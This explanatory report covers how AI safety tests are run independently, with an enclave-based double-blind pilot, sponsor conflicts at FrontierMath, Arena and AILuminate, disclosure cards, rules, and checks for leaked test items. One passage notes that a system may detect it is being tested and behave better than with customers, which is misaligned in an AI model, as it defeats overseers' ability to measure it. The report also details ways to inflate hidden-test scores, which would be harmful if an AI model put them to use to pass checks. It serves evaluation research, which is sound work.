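The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran one of the two evaluations, using prompts from AILuminate's reserve set on subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other, using its own private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both used PySyft, OpenMined's software for running computations on data without sharing it. According to OpenMined's *PySyft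 used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the model's responses either.

The procedure had seven steps, one of them optional:

1. The developer gathers its weights and code, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
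3. Both ask the enclave for an attestation and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange imitation versions of the model or prompts to develop the code with.
5. Both upload their code and secret material over encrypted connections.
6. Each reviews the other's code, with any permitted parts blacked out, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed on in advance.

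AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff grade them. It then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few small-scale measurements, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), which summarises AVERI's account of the pilot. The partners published no safety score for the model.

The pilot therefore shows that the procedure can work, but gives the public no evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is safe. It also doesn't show how much difference hiding the prompts makes, which would take a comparison between hidden prompts and similar ones that the developer had already seen. Because AVERI's staff did the grading, the results wouldn't be directly comparable with AILuminate's published grades.

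Trask and colleagues put the extra processing time below 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA, which makes the chip, not their own measurements. The larger burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review. Trask and colleagues give no total for this time, and the half-hour call in 2024 is a poor guide because it left out most of the work of protecting real secrets.

Model size is another limit, because the pilot used a single NVIDIA H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters needs at least 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 such chips, if each parameter takes up one byte. Spreading a model over many enclaves creates new ways to leak information, because the timing of messages between the chips may reveal something about the model. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to use larger groups of connected enclaves.

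### What attestation proves on the developer's own cloud

An attestation shows that a genuine chip has loaded software with a particular hash. Trask and colleagues argue that, if the software is trustworthy, the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer would have to conspire to read the data. This is less reassuring when the cloud provider has an interest in the test, as in the pilot, where the enclave ran on Google Cloud and the system under test belonged to Google DeepMind.

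Trask and colleagues, half of whom list Google as an affiliation, disclose three weaknesses that make this matter more:

- Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore had to rely on Google to confirm what was running on Google's own machines, and a dishonest service could in principle have approved software that copied the prompts.
- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and compare the hashes, because each build uses private signing keys. The source code is open and someone outside had validated the process for building it, but this is weaker than letting anyone repeat the build.
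- Some of the code that ran Gemini was neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved operations. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have been too much work for the pilot. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It would be more careful to say that Google couldn't see them unless its own services or uninspected code broke the rules. There is no sign that this happened. Even with these weaknesses, the pilot gave much better protection than a no-logging contract. An employee could no longer save the prompts by mistake or read them out of curiosity, and stealing them would probably have taken a deliberate effort by people who controlled several parts of the system.

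The 2024 trial, by contrast, had no real secrets to protect, but the enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA verified the attestation, so Anthropic didn't have to vouch for itself. A future test could combine a real closed model with another company's cloud and a verification service that the evaluator chooses. The developer would then have to trust a competitor's data centre with its weights, the kind of risk enclaves are meant to make acceptable.

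Enclaves can also have undiscovered flaws. *Attestable Audits* cites several attacks researchers have found, and notes that including the enclave's software in the attestation makes it possible to withdraw approval from a vulnerable version. Withdrawing approval protects later tests, but not prompts that an attacker has already copied.

Even with a perfect enclave, the evaluator may not be testing the system that customers use. Attestation can identify the software inside the enclave, but the developer might use different filters, settings or weights in its product. Schnabl and colleagues want to let users verify that they are using a model that passed the audit, which would require the public service to provide attestations too.

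An enclave can't protect test items that have already been exposed. AILuminate's reserve prompts were a good choice because no model had processed them before. Running the official prompts in an enclave would be less useful, since they have already passed through many companies' servers. An enclave also doesn't protect items from a careless supplier, or from an evaluator that quotes them in its report. Developers need to know what went wrong to fix it, so the evaluator could describe the type of failure and write new examples of it. If the evaluator has to show the original items, it can stop using them.

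Secrecy also doesn't prevent a developer from testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous chatbots' responses, before the release of Llama 4. Suppose a developer runs 27 equally safe versions, each with a true violation rate of 2%, on a hidden test of 1,000 items. If their chance errors are independent, the best version will typically have a measured violation rate of about 1.2%, even though the developer hasn't seen any of the items.

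Finally, running a test in an enclave does not correct flaws in the test. If the prompts are unrealistic or the grading is wrong, a double-blind result will be wrong too, and secrecy makes such faults harder to find.

### The cost of secrecy

Tattle had to see a sample of another supplier's Hindi prompts before it could point out that they were about American prejudices. Nobody outside can do this for a completely hidden test. If hundreds of official prompts are ambiguous, badly translated or harmless, the people most likely to notice, such as native speakers and subject experts, will never read them.

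Developers also complain that a company that receives a poor grade can't show that the grader misclassified its responses, because it can see neither the prompts nor the grader. The complaint is reasonable for AILuminate, whose grader flags many acceptable responses. An independent reviewer with access to the prompts and the grader could check a random sample of the flagged responses and report how many were real violations.

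A similar review of the test items would help. An evaluator could let a few outside experts read the hidden set under a confidentiality agreement and publish their findings without the prompts. The reviewers should include people who had no part in writing the items, and none of them should work for a developer whose systems will be tested.

Publishing a random sample of a test's prompts lets many more people check for faulty ones. If 3% of the prompts are faulty, readers of a sample of 1,200 should find about 36, enough to estimate the share to within about one percentage point. If careful readers find none, the true share is probably below 0.25%. These estimates hold only if the published prompts are drawn at random from the same pool as the hidden ones and the evaluator doesn't remove weak prompts first. The evaluator should then exclude the published prompts, and any variants of them,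 from the official score.

MLCommons also plans to record who wrote each prompt, when and how they wrote it, and why MLCommons included it, so that auditors can examine the process. It wants to measure what share of the prompts qualified people have reviewed, and to send those reviewers the prompts that are hardest for the grader to judge. MLCommons argues that outsiders can criticise and improve these methods without seeing the prompts. They can, but a well-documented process can still produce bad prompts, so somebody independent still has to read them.

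## Who pays for, owns and runs the test

A developer that has never seen a test item can still influence the result. It may have paid for the test, helped to decide which hazards count, or picked the version of its model that the evaluator tests. It may also have the right to stop publication. Many of these arrangements have an innocent reason, since tests cost a lot of money and only the developer can give access to an unreleased model. But each one gives an interested party some control, and each safeguard has a cost:

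| Where a developer can have influence | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Money from governments, foundations or a pool that no single developer dominates, agreed before testing | Usually less money, and more time spent raising it |
| Ownership of the items | The evaluator owns the items and gives the developer no copies | Developers have less reason to pay, because they can't use the items in their own research |
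| Choice of hazards | People with no stake in a tested system make the final choice and publish the proposals they rejected | Slower decisions, and developers may reject the test |
| Access terms | One written agreement for all developers, covering time, number of prompts and filters | Some developers may refuse to take part |
| Version tested | A limit on the number of versions, a public record of each, and a final test of the released version on fresh items | More test runs and more items |
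| Delaying or withholding results | Publication by default, after a fixed period for corrections and urgent repairs | Fewer volunteers, especially among developers that expect a poor result |

If developers can withhold results, the published results can be misleading even when every number is correct. Suppose 20 systems take a test, ten with a violation rate of 1% and ten with a rate of 5%. If the developers of eight of the worse systems withhold their results, the published rates average 1.7%, while the average for all 20 is 3%. A short delay is easier to justify, because a developer may need a few weeks to repair a dangerous fault before criminals read about it. The contract should set the length of the delay before anyone knows the score.

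### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. It measures capability, not safety, but a safety test could have the same conflict of interest. Mathematicians wrote the problems under confidentiality agreements, with instructions not to discuss them by email or put them into online editing tools. Many assumed that no AI company would see their work.

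On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, up from 2% for earlier models. On the same day, Epoch AI released the fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, which thanked OpenAI for its support. The first four versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wide attention to the connection. Its author wrote that many contributors had not known who was paying, and that OpenAI, according to second-hand information, had the problems and answers.

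In January 2025, Epoch AI confirmed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a holdout set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before OpenAI announced o3's score.

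Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied under the LessWrong post that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI had tested o3 itself. According to a comment that a reader copied into the discussion, Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

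There is no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But people in the discussion pointed out that a developer that promises not to train on the problems can still do something similar by running many experimental models on them and keeping whichever changes raise the score. No other developer could do this with FrontierMath, so the arrangement also made comparisons between companies less fair.

A holdout set like this would protect a safety test much less than it protects FrontierMath. OpenAI was to receive the 50 holdout problems without their solutions, which are hard to work out. A developer that received 50 harmful prompts without the grading rules could easily write safe responses and train on them.

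Epoch AI measured about 10% when it tested the released version of o3 in April 2025. OpenAI's figure came from an earlier version on a smaller set of problems, probably with more computing power, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But the difference shows why buyers should want someone other than the seller to test the version being sold.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to the data before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now lists the donations of $70,000 or more that it receives, including $70,000 from the funder Coefficient Giving in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath. Our World in Data, which publishes charts of research data, states in its description of the FrontierMath scores that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has models among those tested. These changes let readers allow for the conflict of interest, but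 they don't remove it. OpenAI had meanwhile commissioned a further set of harder problems.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of many versions

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, vote between two anonymous models at a time. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a score for each model, based on which models it beat and how strong they were. The public writes the prompts, so no developer owns them or chooses the topics.

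Developers could still choose which scores became public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some developers privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the version they released. Besides the 27 versions it tested before Llama 4, Meta tested 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten versions on the main leaderboard between January and March. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

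#### Why the best of ten scores too high

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each score has an independent, normally distributed random error. Each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors too high, so the chance that all ten are below that limit is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The best score is therefore at least 1.5 standard errors too high about half the time, and its average error is 1.54 standard errors.

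The same calculation works for a safety test. The last column below extends the earlier example of versions that all have a true violation rate of 2%, on a test of 1,000 items:

| Equal versions tested | Average error of the best score, in standard errors | Average violation rate of the best version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.75% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.35% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.1% |

A larger test reduces the problem because the standard error is smaller. With 12,000 items, the best of ten versions would average 1.8%. Giving every version the same items also reduces it, because their errors are then correlated. A correlation of 0.75, for example, would halve the best version's advantage. On Arena, different visitors judge each version, so the errors are closer to independent.

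#### How much the private tests mattered

To see the effect in practice, Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small model from the company Cohere. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can publish whichever score is higher benefits from this noise. Each score had a margin of about 20 points, which implies a standard error of about 10, so two identical copies would typically differ by about 12 points by chance.

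Arena had a better objection about the size of the benefit. In a simulation, Singh, Nan and colleagues found that testing many versions could add a great deal to the best score, but their paper is inconsistent about how much. One passage gives about 100 points for ten versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Arena's organisers objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulated versions differed in true quality, by an amount the researchers had chosen. The simulated gain therefore came partly from finding a better version and partly from luck.

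In the organisers' own simulation, which used real Arena data and identical versions, the best of 50 gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes. By the calculation in the table, that implies a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of ten would gain 7 or 8. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B were much further apart, at 38 points. Luck probably mattered less on Arena than the chance to find out which version voters preferred.

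Arena considers it part of a benchmark's job to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the version that wins votes is also better in use and is the one customers get. Neither was clear with Maverick, one of Meta's Llama 4 models. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, says that Maverick rose to second place and then puzzled users who didn't find it that good. Meta may have submitted a version to Arena that was "optimized for conversationality" and slightly different from the one it released.

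Private testing also gives developers data. Singh, Nan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related test. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on Arena itself.

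The critics had an interest too, since eight of the paper's 13 authors worked for Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere competes with the companies the paper criticises. They disclose this, and say they began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in few contests. Their main recommendations are to publish every submitted version's score permanently and to limit each provider to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time.

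Arena adopted neither. Its September 2025 policy, published under its earlier name, LMArena, lets any developer test several unreleased versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. If the developer releases one, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. Fresh votes reduce the error due to luck, but if Arena keeps the old votes in the average, half of that error remains when there are as many fresh votes as old ones. A safety evaluator could avoid this error by testing the chosen version on new items and publishing only that result.

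Hiding the scores of unsuccessful model versions also deprives readers of information that would help them judge how well a company is doing at building useful models. The software developer Simon Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing this.

Arena has a newer conflict of interest because some of the companies it ranks are now its customers. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025, and by June 2026 was earning money at a rate of $100 million a year. Arena now has more to lose by offending a large developer than it did as a university project, though this doesn't show that payments affect its rankings.

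### AILuminate's sponsors and rules

Tested companies helped to fund AILuminate, and their staff also helped to design it. Ghosh, the first author of the AILuminate paper, works for NVIDIA, and the main authors include people from Meta and Google DeepMind. One of the three chairs, Peter Mattson, works for Google. The working group was open to anyone and made design decisions, including the choice of hazards, by consensus. Consensus can stop one company from imposing its preferences, but it can also let a company keep out a hazard that its models handle badly. There is no evidence that this happened, but readers could judge better if MLCommons published the hazards the group considered and rejected.

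For the first results, MLCommons chose systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them. Sponsors of the work could also choose to be included. Sponsorship doesn't raise a system's grade, because every system gets the same items and grader. But a sponsor that expects a poor grade can decline, so the sponsors' systems on the results page may be safer than those of sponsors in general.

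MLCommons has several rules against gaming the test. A developer may not study the topics in the hazard categories and tune its system to selectively refuse questions about them. If a developer advertises a grade, its product must have the same weights, safety features and system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model) as the system MLCommons tested. This rule would cover a case like Maverick's. MLCommons can check compliance by technical means and by asking developers for regular declarations. It can correct false claims publicly, restrict use of its trademark or ban a system permanently.

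The first of these rules is hard to enforce. Training a chatbot to refuse more questions about weapons may look the same from outside whether the aim is safety or a better grade, and the company declaring its aim has an interest in the answer. Practice is also hard to separate from tuning. The licence forbids training on the practice prompts, yet MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* describe the offline practice test as a tool for "iterative in-house alignment". A developer can apparently use the prompts to decide which training changes to keep, as long as it doesn't train on them. Critics of FrontierMath worried about this same use.

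According to the appendix to the AILuminate paper, MLCommons does not allow evaluation on demand, which makes it harder for developers to submit many versions and keep the best. MLCommons (2026) has since announced an assurance programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, that will offer practice and official tests before a model's release. If developers can buy several official tests, MLCommons should publish how many each developer took.

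The *Messaging Guidelines* ban everyone, not only developers, from publishing demo and practice results. Taken literally, this stops an independent researcher from publishing an unflattering score, and the guidelines don't require MLCommons to publish every official result. An exception for researchers who clearly label their results as unofficial would reduce this problem.

### Why evaluators work with developers anyway

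Developers know things that outsiders don't, such as what real attacks on their products look like, which filters are running and why a model gave a strange response. An evaluator also needs their permission to send thousands of harmful prompts to a closed model. A test affects behaviour only if companies use it. MLCommons wants its assurance programme to produce a simple risk label for buyers, which would be of little use if the largest developers refused to take part.

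The argument against involving these companies is that they then influence the standard by which others judge them. They may favour tests for hazards they have already reduced, definitions that suit their policies or thresholds they expect to meet. This can happen without dishonesty, because engineers naturally think first of the problems they have worked on. Companies outside the group, and people harmed by hazards that nobody in it proposed, have less say.

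An evaluator that works with a developer can still publish results unfavourable to that developer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a set of 17 benchmarks from the safety company Gray Swan, which is also releasing 12 new benchmarks developed with NVIDIA. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result on the tracker's prompt-injection test, failing in 94.3% of cases within 15 attacks. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. One unfavourable result can't prove that an evaluator is independent, but self-funding and control of the findings are good conditions to ask for.

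Developers can reasonably suggest hazards, explain how their systems work and correct factual errors in a draft report, but people without a stake in the results should choose the test items, set the thresholds and decide what to publish. This arrangement still depends on developers giving evaluators access to their systems, which many independent evaluators can't count on.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some evaluators were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Several evaluators often had to share one connection that limited how many prompts they could send. Suppose five evaluators equally share a connection that accepts ten prompts a minute. Each can send 2,880 prompts a day, so running 12,000 items once takes more than four days. If the developer allows only three days, each evaluator has to drop over a quarter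 of the items.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributes the short testing periods and limited connections to this dependence. It could also lead an evaluator to soften a report or avoid a test that a developer dislikes, even if the developer never asks. An evaluator funded by a government or foundation has the same problem if the developer can refuse access next time.

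Testing after release avoids some of this pressure, because anyone can buy access to a public product. But it comes too late to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research argues that even testing just before release is too late, because a model could cause harm during training or internal tests. Outside evaluators would need still more cooperation from developers to test models that early.

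### What evaluators should disclose

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report cover six subjects:

- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what changes would make the result out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, computing power and money they had
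- how the developer or someone else chose them, and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

They scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, giving 0 for no information on a subject, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.15 on methods but only 0.35 on access, and 0.15 on selection and payment. Seventeen of the 20 had nothing about selection or payment, including every report from METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI safety institute. The three exceptions came from developers. The scores measure only how much a report discloses, so a report with a low score could still describe a careful and honest test.

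If OpenAI had published an audit card with o3's FrontierMath score, readers would have learned that the company paid for the problems, owned them, could see the solutions and ran the test itself. For a safety test, the card should also include how many versions the developer submitted, whether the developer could see the report before publication, and whether it could delay or stop publication. The evaluator may have to keep some details confidential, but it can say that it has left something out.

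AVERI, which took part in the double-blind pilot, defines four assurance levels in its January 2026 framework for auditing frontier AI companies. They range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checks that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The higher levels require much more access to private information. If a report states its level, readers can tell whether the auditor verified the company's statements or largely had to accept them.

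### What current rules require

The requirement that test data be independent of training data is well established in medicine. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom included it in their guiding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. Under this principle, developers should consider every way the two sets might be connected, such as through shared patients, hospitals or collection methods. The principle doesn't require someone other than the developer to run the test, so a company can follow it and still have an interest in the result.

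Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are when a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, and when the company searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

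The United States has a newer, looser arrangement. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, an independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether each company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and will report to a committee of independent directors on the company's board.

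This is different from a safety test of a model. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring works as designed without measuring how often its chatbot helps with a crime. The company also hires the auditor, and the quoted clauses don't require the auditor to publish anything.

The White House met the companies again on 3 December 2026 to set dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before there is a standard to audit against.

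## Detecting leaked or overused items and replacing them

A test set that is hard and hidden at first doesn't stay that way. Its items can enter the training data of later systems, and developers can keep adjusting their systems in response to their scores. A system that can search the web or open files may find the answers during the test. A system may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a customer.

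All of these can lower the violation rate without making the system safer in use, but they need different remedies. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five routes by which answers reach a system and concludes that a private test set closes only one, the leak of the items themselves. A system may also have trained on the documents that the items came from, on reports of later events that settled a question, or on so many similar items that it has learnt the pattern, or it may get the answer during the test. Learning the pattern is a particular risk for AILuminate because its practice set is large.

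### Checks for leaked items

The most direct check is to search the training data for the test's items. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) did this with a collection of safety texts used to train its models. The collection contained 2 of the 520 AdvBench prompts, 3 of 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, and 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, another set of harmful requests. Of those 196, 185 matched word for word. The researchers left the overlapping BeaverTails prompts out of their results. The figures for commercial chatbots could be very different, but these show that the share of prompts found in training data can vary widely between safety tests. Most other measurements of leaks concern tests of knowledge, mathematics or coding. Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, and a search for exact matches misses paraphrases.

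A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a test put in every file of items. Developers can then search their training data for the code and exclude any document that contains it. An outsider can also prompt a model to complete the code, and a model that succeeds has almost certainly trained on one of the files or on a page that quoted the code. The check misses copies that someone posted without the code, and it fails if a developer strips the code out. It also can't detect prompts that leak from a developer's servers, because the code is in the file and not in the prompts. Decoy prompts can help detect those leaks. If a few prompts describe an invented person whose details appear nowhere else, a later model that can produce those details has probably trained on the test. AILuminate has no canary data, according to Ghosh and colleagues' checklist, and MLCommons doesn't monitor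 the internet for copies of its prompts.

#### Likelihood tests

A language model usually assigns a higher probability to text that it saw in training. Likelihood tests use this to detect training data, but models also assign high probabilities to predictable text that they haven't seen. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) tried two common likelihood tests on 11 open models with known training data. They measured how often each test ranked a dataset that the model had seen above one that it hadn't. The tests scored 0.59 and 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1.

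The researchers' own method scored 0.95 and doesn't need the probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely reveal. It prompts the model for the next word of a text twice, once with related documents before it and once without. Related documents tend to help with unfamiliar text but interfere with text that the model has memorised. However, the method gave no clear results on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied like assistants instead of continuing the text, and produced the expected word only about 1% of the time.

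#### Completion tests

In a completion test, the evaluator gives a model the beginning of an item and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. A model may be able to do this for an item it has never seen if the rest is easy to guess. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) tested seven open models on recent competition problems that most of them could not have seen. When given the first 80% of each problem, the models completed 8.6% of the problems exactly, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" remained. They completed none when given 60% or less.

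Anand therefore recommends giving the model at most 60% of an item and leaving at least 15 words to complete. An item needs about 38 words to meet both limits when cut at 60%. For shorter items, which include many safety prompts, the evaluator has to give less than 60%, so the model has less text to prompt recall. The completion test also misses some models that probably benefited from a leak. An earlier study had found that one mathematics model could complete 54.6% of the problems in a well-known test from their first 60%. A second model, which developers made by training the first one further, showed almost no sign of special recall. It may have lost the exact wording while still benefiting from the leak.

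*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, which counts an item as leaked only if the model writes out the whole item and its answer without being given any part of it. After answering one question, the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next questions in the test, in order, and reproduced a typing error. (A base model hasn't yet had the training that turns it into a chatbot.) It reproduced 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among four models.

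A model reciting a test item is very strong evidence that the item leaked, but a failure to recite it proves little, since a model can learn from an item without being able to recite it. Marking leaked items wrong may also be too harsh, because the model could have solved some of them anyway. Checking for recitation is harder in safety tests, where an item usually has a grading rule instead of one correct answer to recite.

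#### Paraphrased twins

An evaluator can also write a twin for each item, with the same meaning and difficulty but different wording. A system that has memorised the originals should do worse on the twins. Suppose a chatbot is tested on 1,000 pairs and fails only the original in 5 pairs and only the twin in 20. The difference is (20 − 5)/√(20 + 5), or 3 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. The evaluator needs many pairs because even a rewording that keeps the meaning can greatly change how likely one prompt is to produce a harmful response.

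The twins also have to be equally hard. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 89 coding tasks and on versions with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of the originals and 68.0% of the changed versions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of the drop may come from memorization of the originals, but some of the changes may have made the tasks harder. Twins also fail to detect leakage when a developer has trained on many paraphrases, because the system then does well on both versions.

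#### What a clean result means

A check that finds nothing may mean that the test is clean or that the check is weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for telling these apart. To have an 80% chance of detecting a leak, the number of items checked has to be about

(2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of items that leaked, and e is the gap between the check's average scores for leaked and clean items, in standard deviations. If e is 0.5 and 10% of the items leaked, the evaluator needs to check about 2,500 items. If only 2% leaked, the evaluator needs about 62,000, more than five times the size of AILuminate's official set. Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable when the number of items it gave was small, so it is more useful for ruling out checks that would need too many items than for planning small ones.

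In one cited study of 25 models, only 201 of 335 contamination checks reached the right answer. An evaluator that reports "no contamination found" should therefore state which check it used, what access it had and the smallest leak the check could have found. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly recommends treating such a result as limited by the method and the access.

### Comparing practice and official results

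AILuminate's separate practice and official prompts allow a simpler check that doesn't require access to the model's training data or probabilities. If a developer has tuned a system to the practice prompts, the system should do better on them than on the official ones.

Suppose a system violates the rules on 1.0% of practice items and 1.6% of official items. With 12,000 items in each set, that is 120 violations against 192. If the two true rates were equal, the best estimate of both would be 1.3%, and the standard error of the difference would be

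√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is 1.3% and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the sets. This gives 0.15 percentage points, so the gap of 0.6 points is about 4.1 standard errors (z = 4.1). Chance would produce a gap that large about once in 24,000 comparisons. With 1,000 items in each set, the same rates mean 10 violations against 16, and z is only 1.2. Chance would produce a gap at least that large almost a quarter of the time, so there would be no reason to act on it.

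The comparison is much less sensitive for a single AILuminate hazard, because each set has only 1,000 items for it. If a system fails on 1% of the practice items for that hazard, its true failure rate on the official items would have to be about 2.7% for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

#### Gaps caused by unequal difficulty

A gap can also appear because the official items are harder. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found that one safety filter correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The new prompts also used different kinds of attack, so nobody can tell how much of the gap came from leaks.

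If the evaluator pools all the finished prompts and assigns them to the two sets at random, any difference in difficulty between the sets is due to chance, and the standard error already allows for it. This no longer holds if a different supplier writes the official set, or if someone removes the weak prompts from only one set.

If items are split at random, variants of one seed prompt can end up in both sets. Tuning on the practice set then also improves the official score, which hides the gap between the two scores. Keeping all variants of a seed in the same set avoids this but makes the comparison less precise. With ten variants per seed and a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the z of 4.1 falls to about 1.7. Keeping variants together is still better, but the evaluator then needs more seeds.

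The same grader also has to score both tests. For AILuminate, that means comparing the official test with the online practice test, because the offline practice test uses a different grader.

Evaluators can also use open-weight models released before the practice set as controls, since those models can't have trained on it. If several of them also do worse on the official items than on the practice items, the official items are probably harder, and the evaluator should subtract that difference from the tested model's gap before suspecting its developer.

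A real gap can arise without misconduct. MLCommons gives developers the practice prompts so that they can find problems, and fixing those problems may help more with similar prompts than with others. In that case, the official rate of 1.6% is still a fair estimate, but the practice rate is unreliable. Even if there is no gap, the official items may have leaked too, or the developer may have tuned its system to official scores.

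### How repeated scores wear out a hidden set

A developer can learn about hidden items from the scores alone. As an extreme example, suppose the right decision on each test item is either to refuse or to answer. A developer who has never seen the items builds 100 useless filters, each of which assigns every prompt a fixed decision by coin flip. The developer submits them one at a time and receives scores close to 50%, then reverses the decisions of every filter that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote of all 100 on each prompt.

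On new items, the vote is still right half the time. On the hidden items it does better, because each score revealed slightly which way that filter's coin flips leaned:

| Items in the hidden set | Filters submitted | Expected score of the best filter | Expected score of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 100 | 51.1% | 52.9% |
| 12,000 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 59.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 54.0% | 60.0% |
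| 1,000 | 1,000 | 55.1% | 79% |

Publishing the best of many versions also inflates the score through luck, but this error grows slowly, roughly with √(log k/n) for k submissions and n test items. When a developer uses earlier scores to design later submissions, the error can grow with √(k/n), so a hundred times as many submissions can make it ten times as large. No real developer would submit random answers, but one that keeps whichever training changes improve the official score uses the same information less efficiently.

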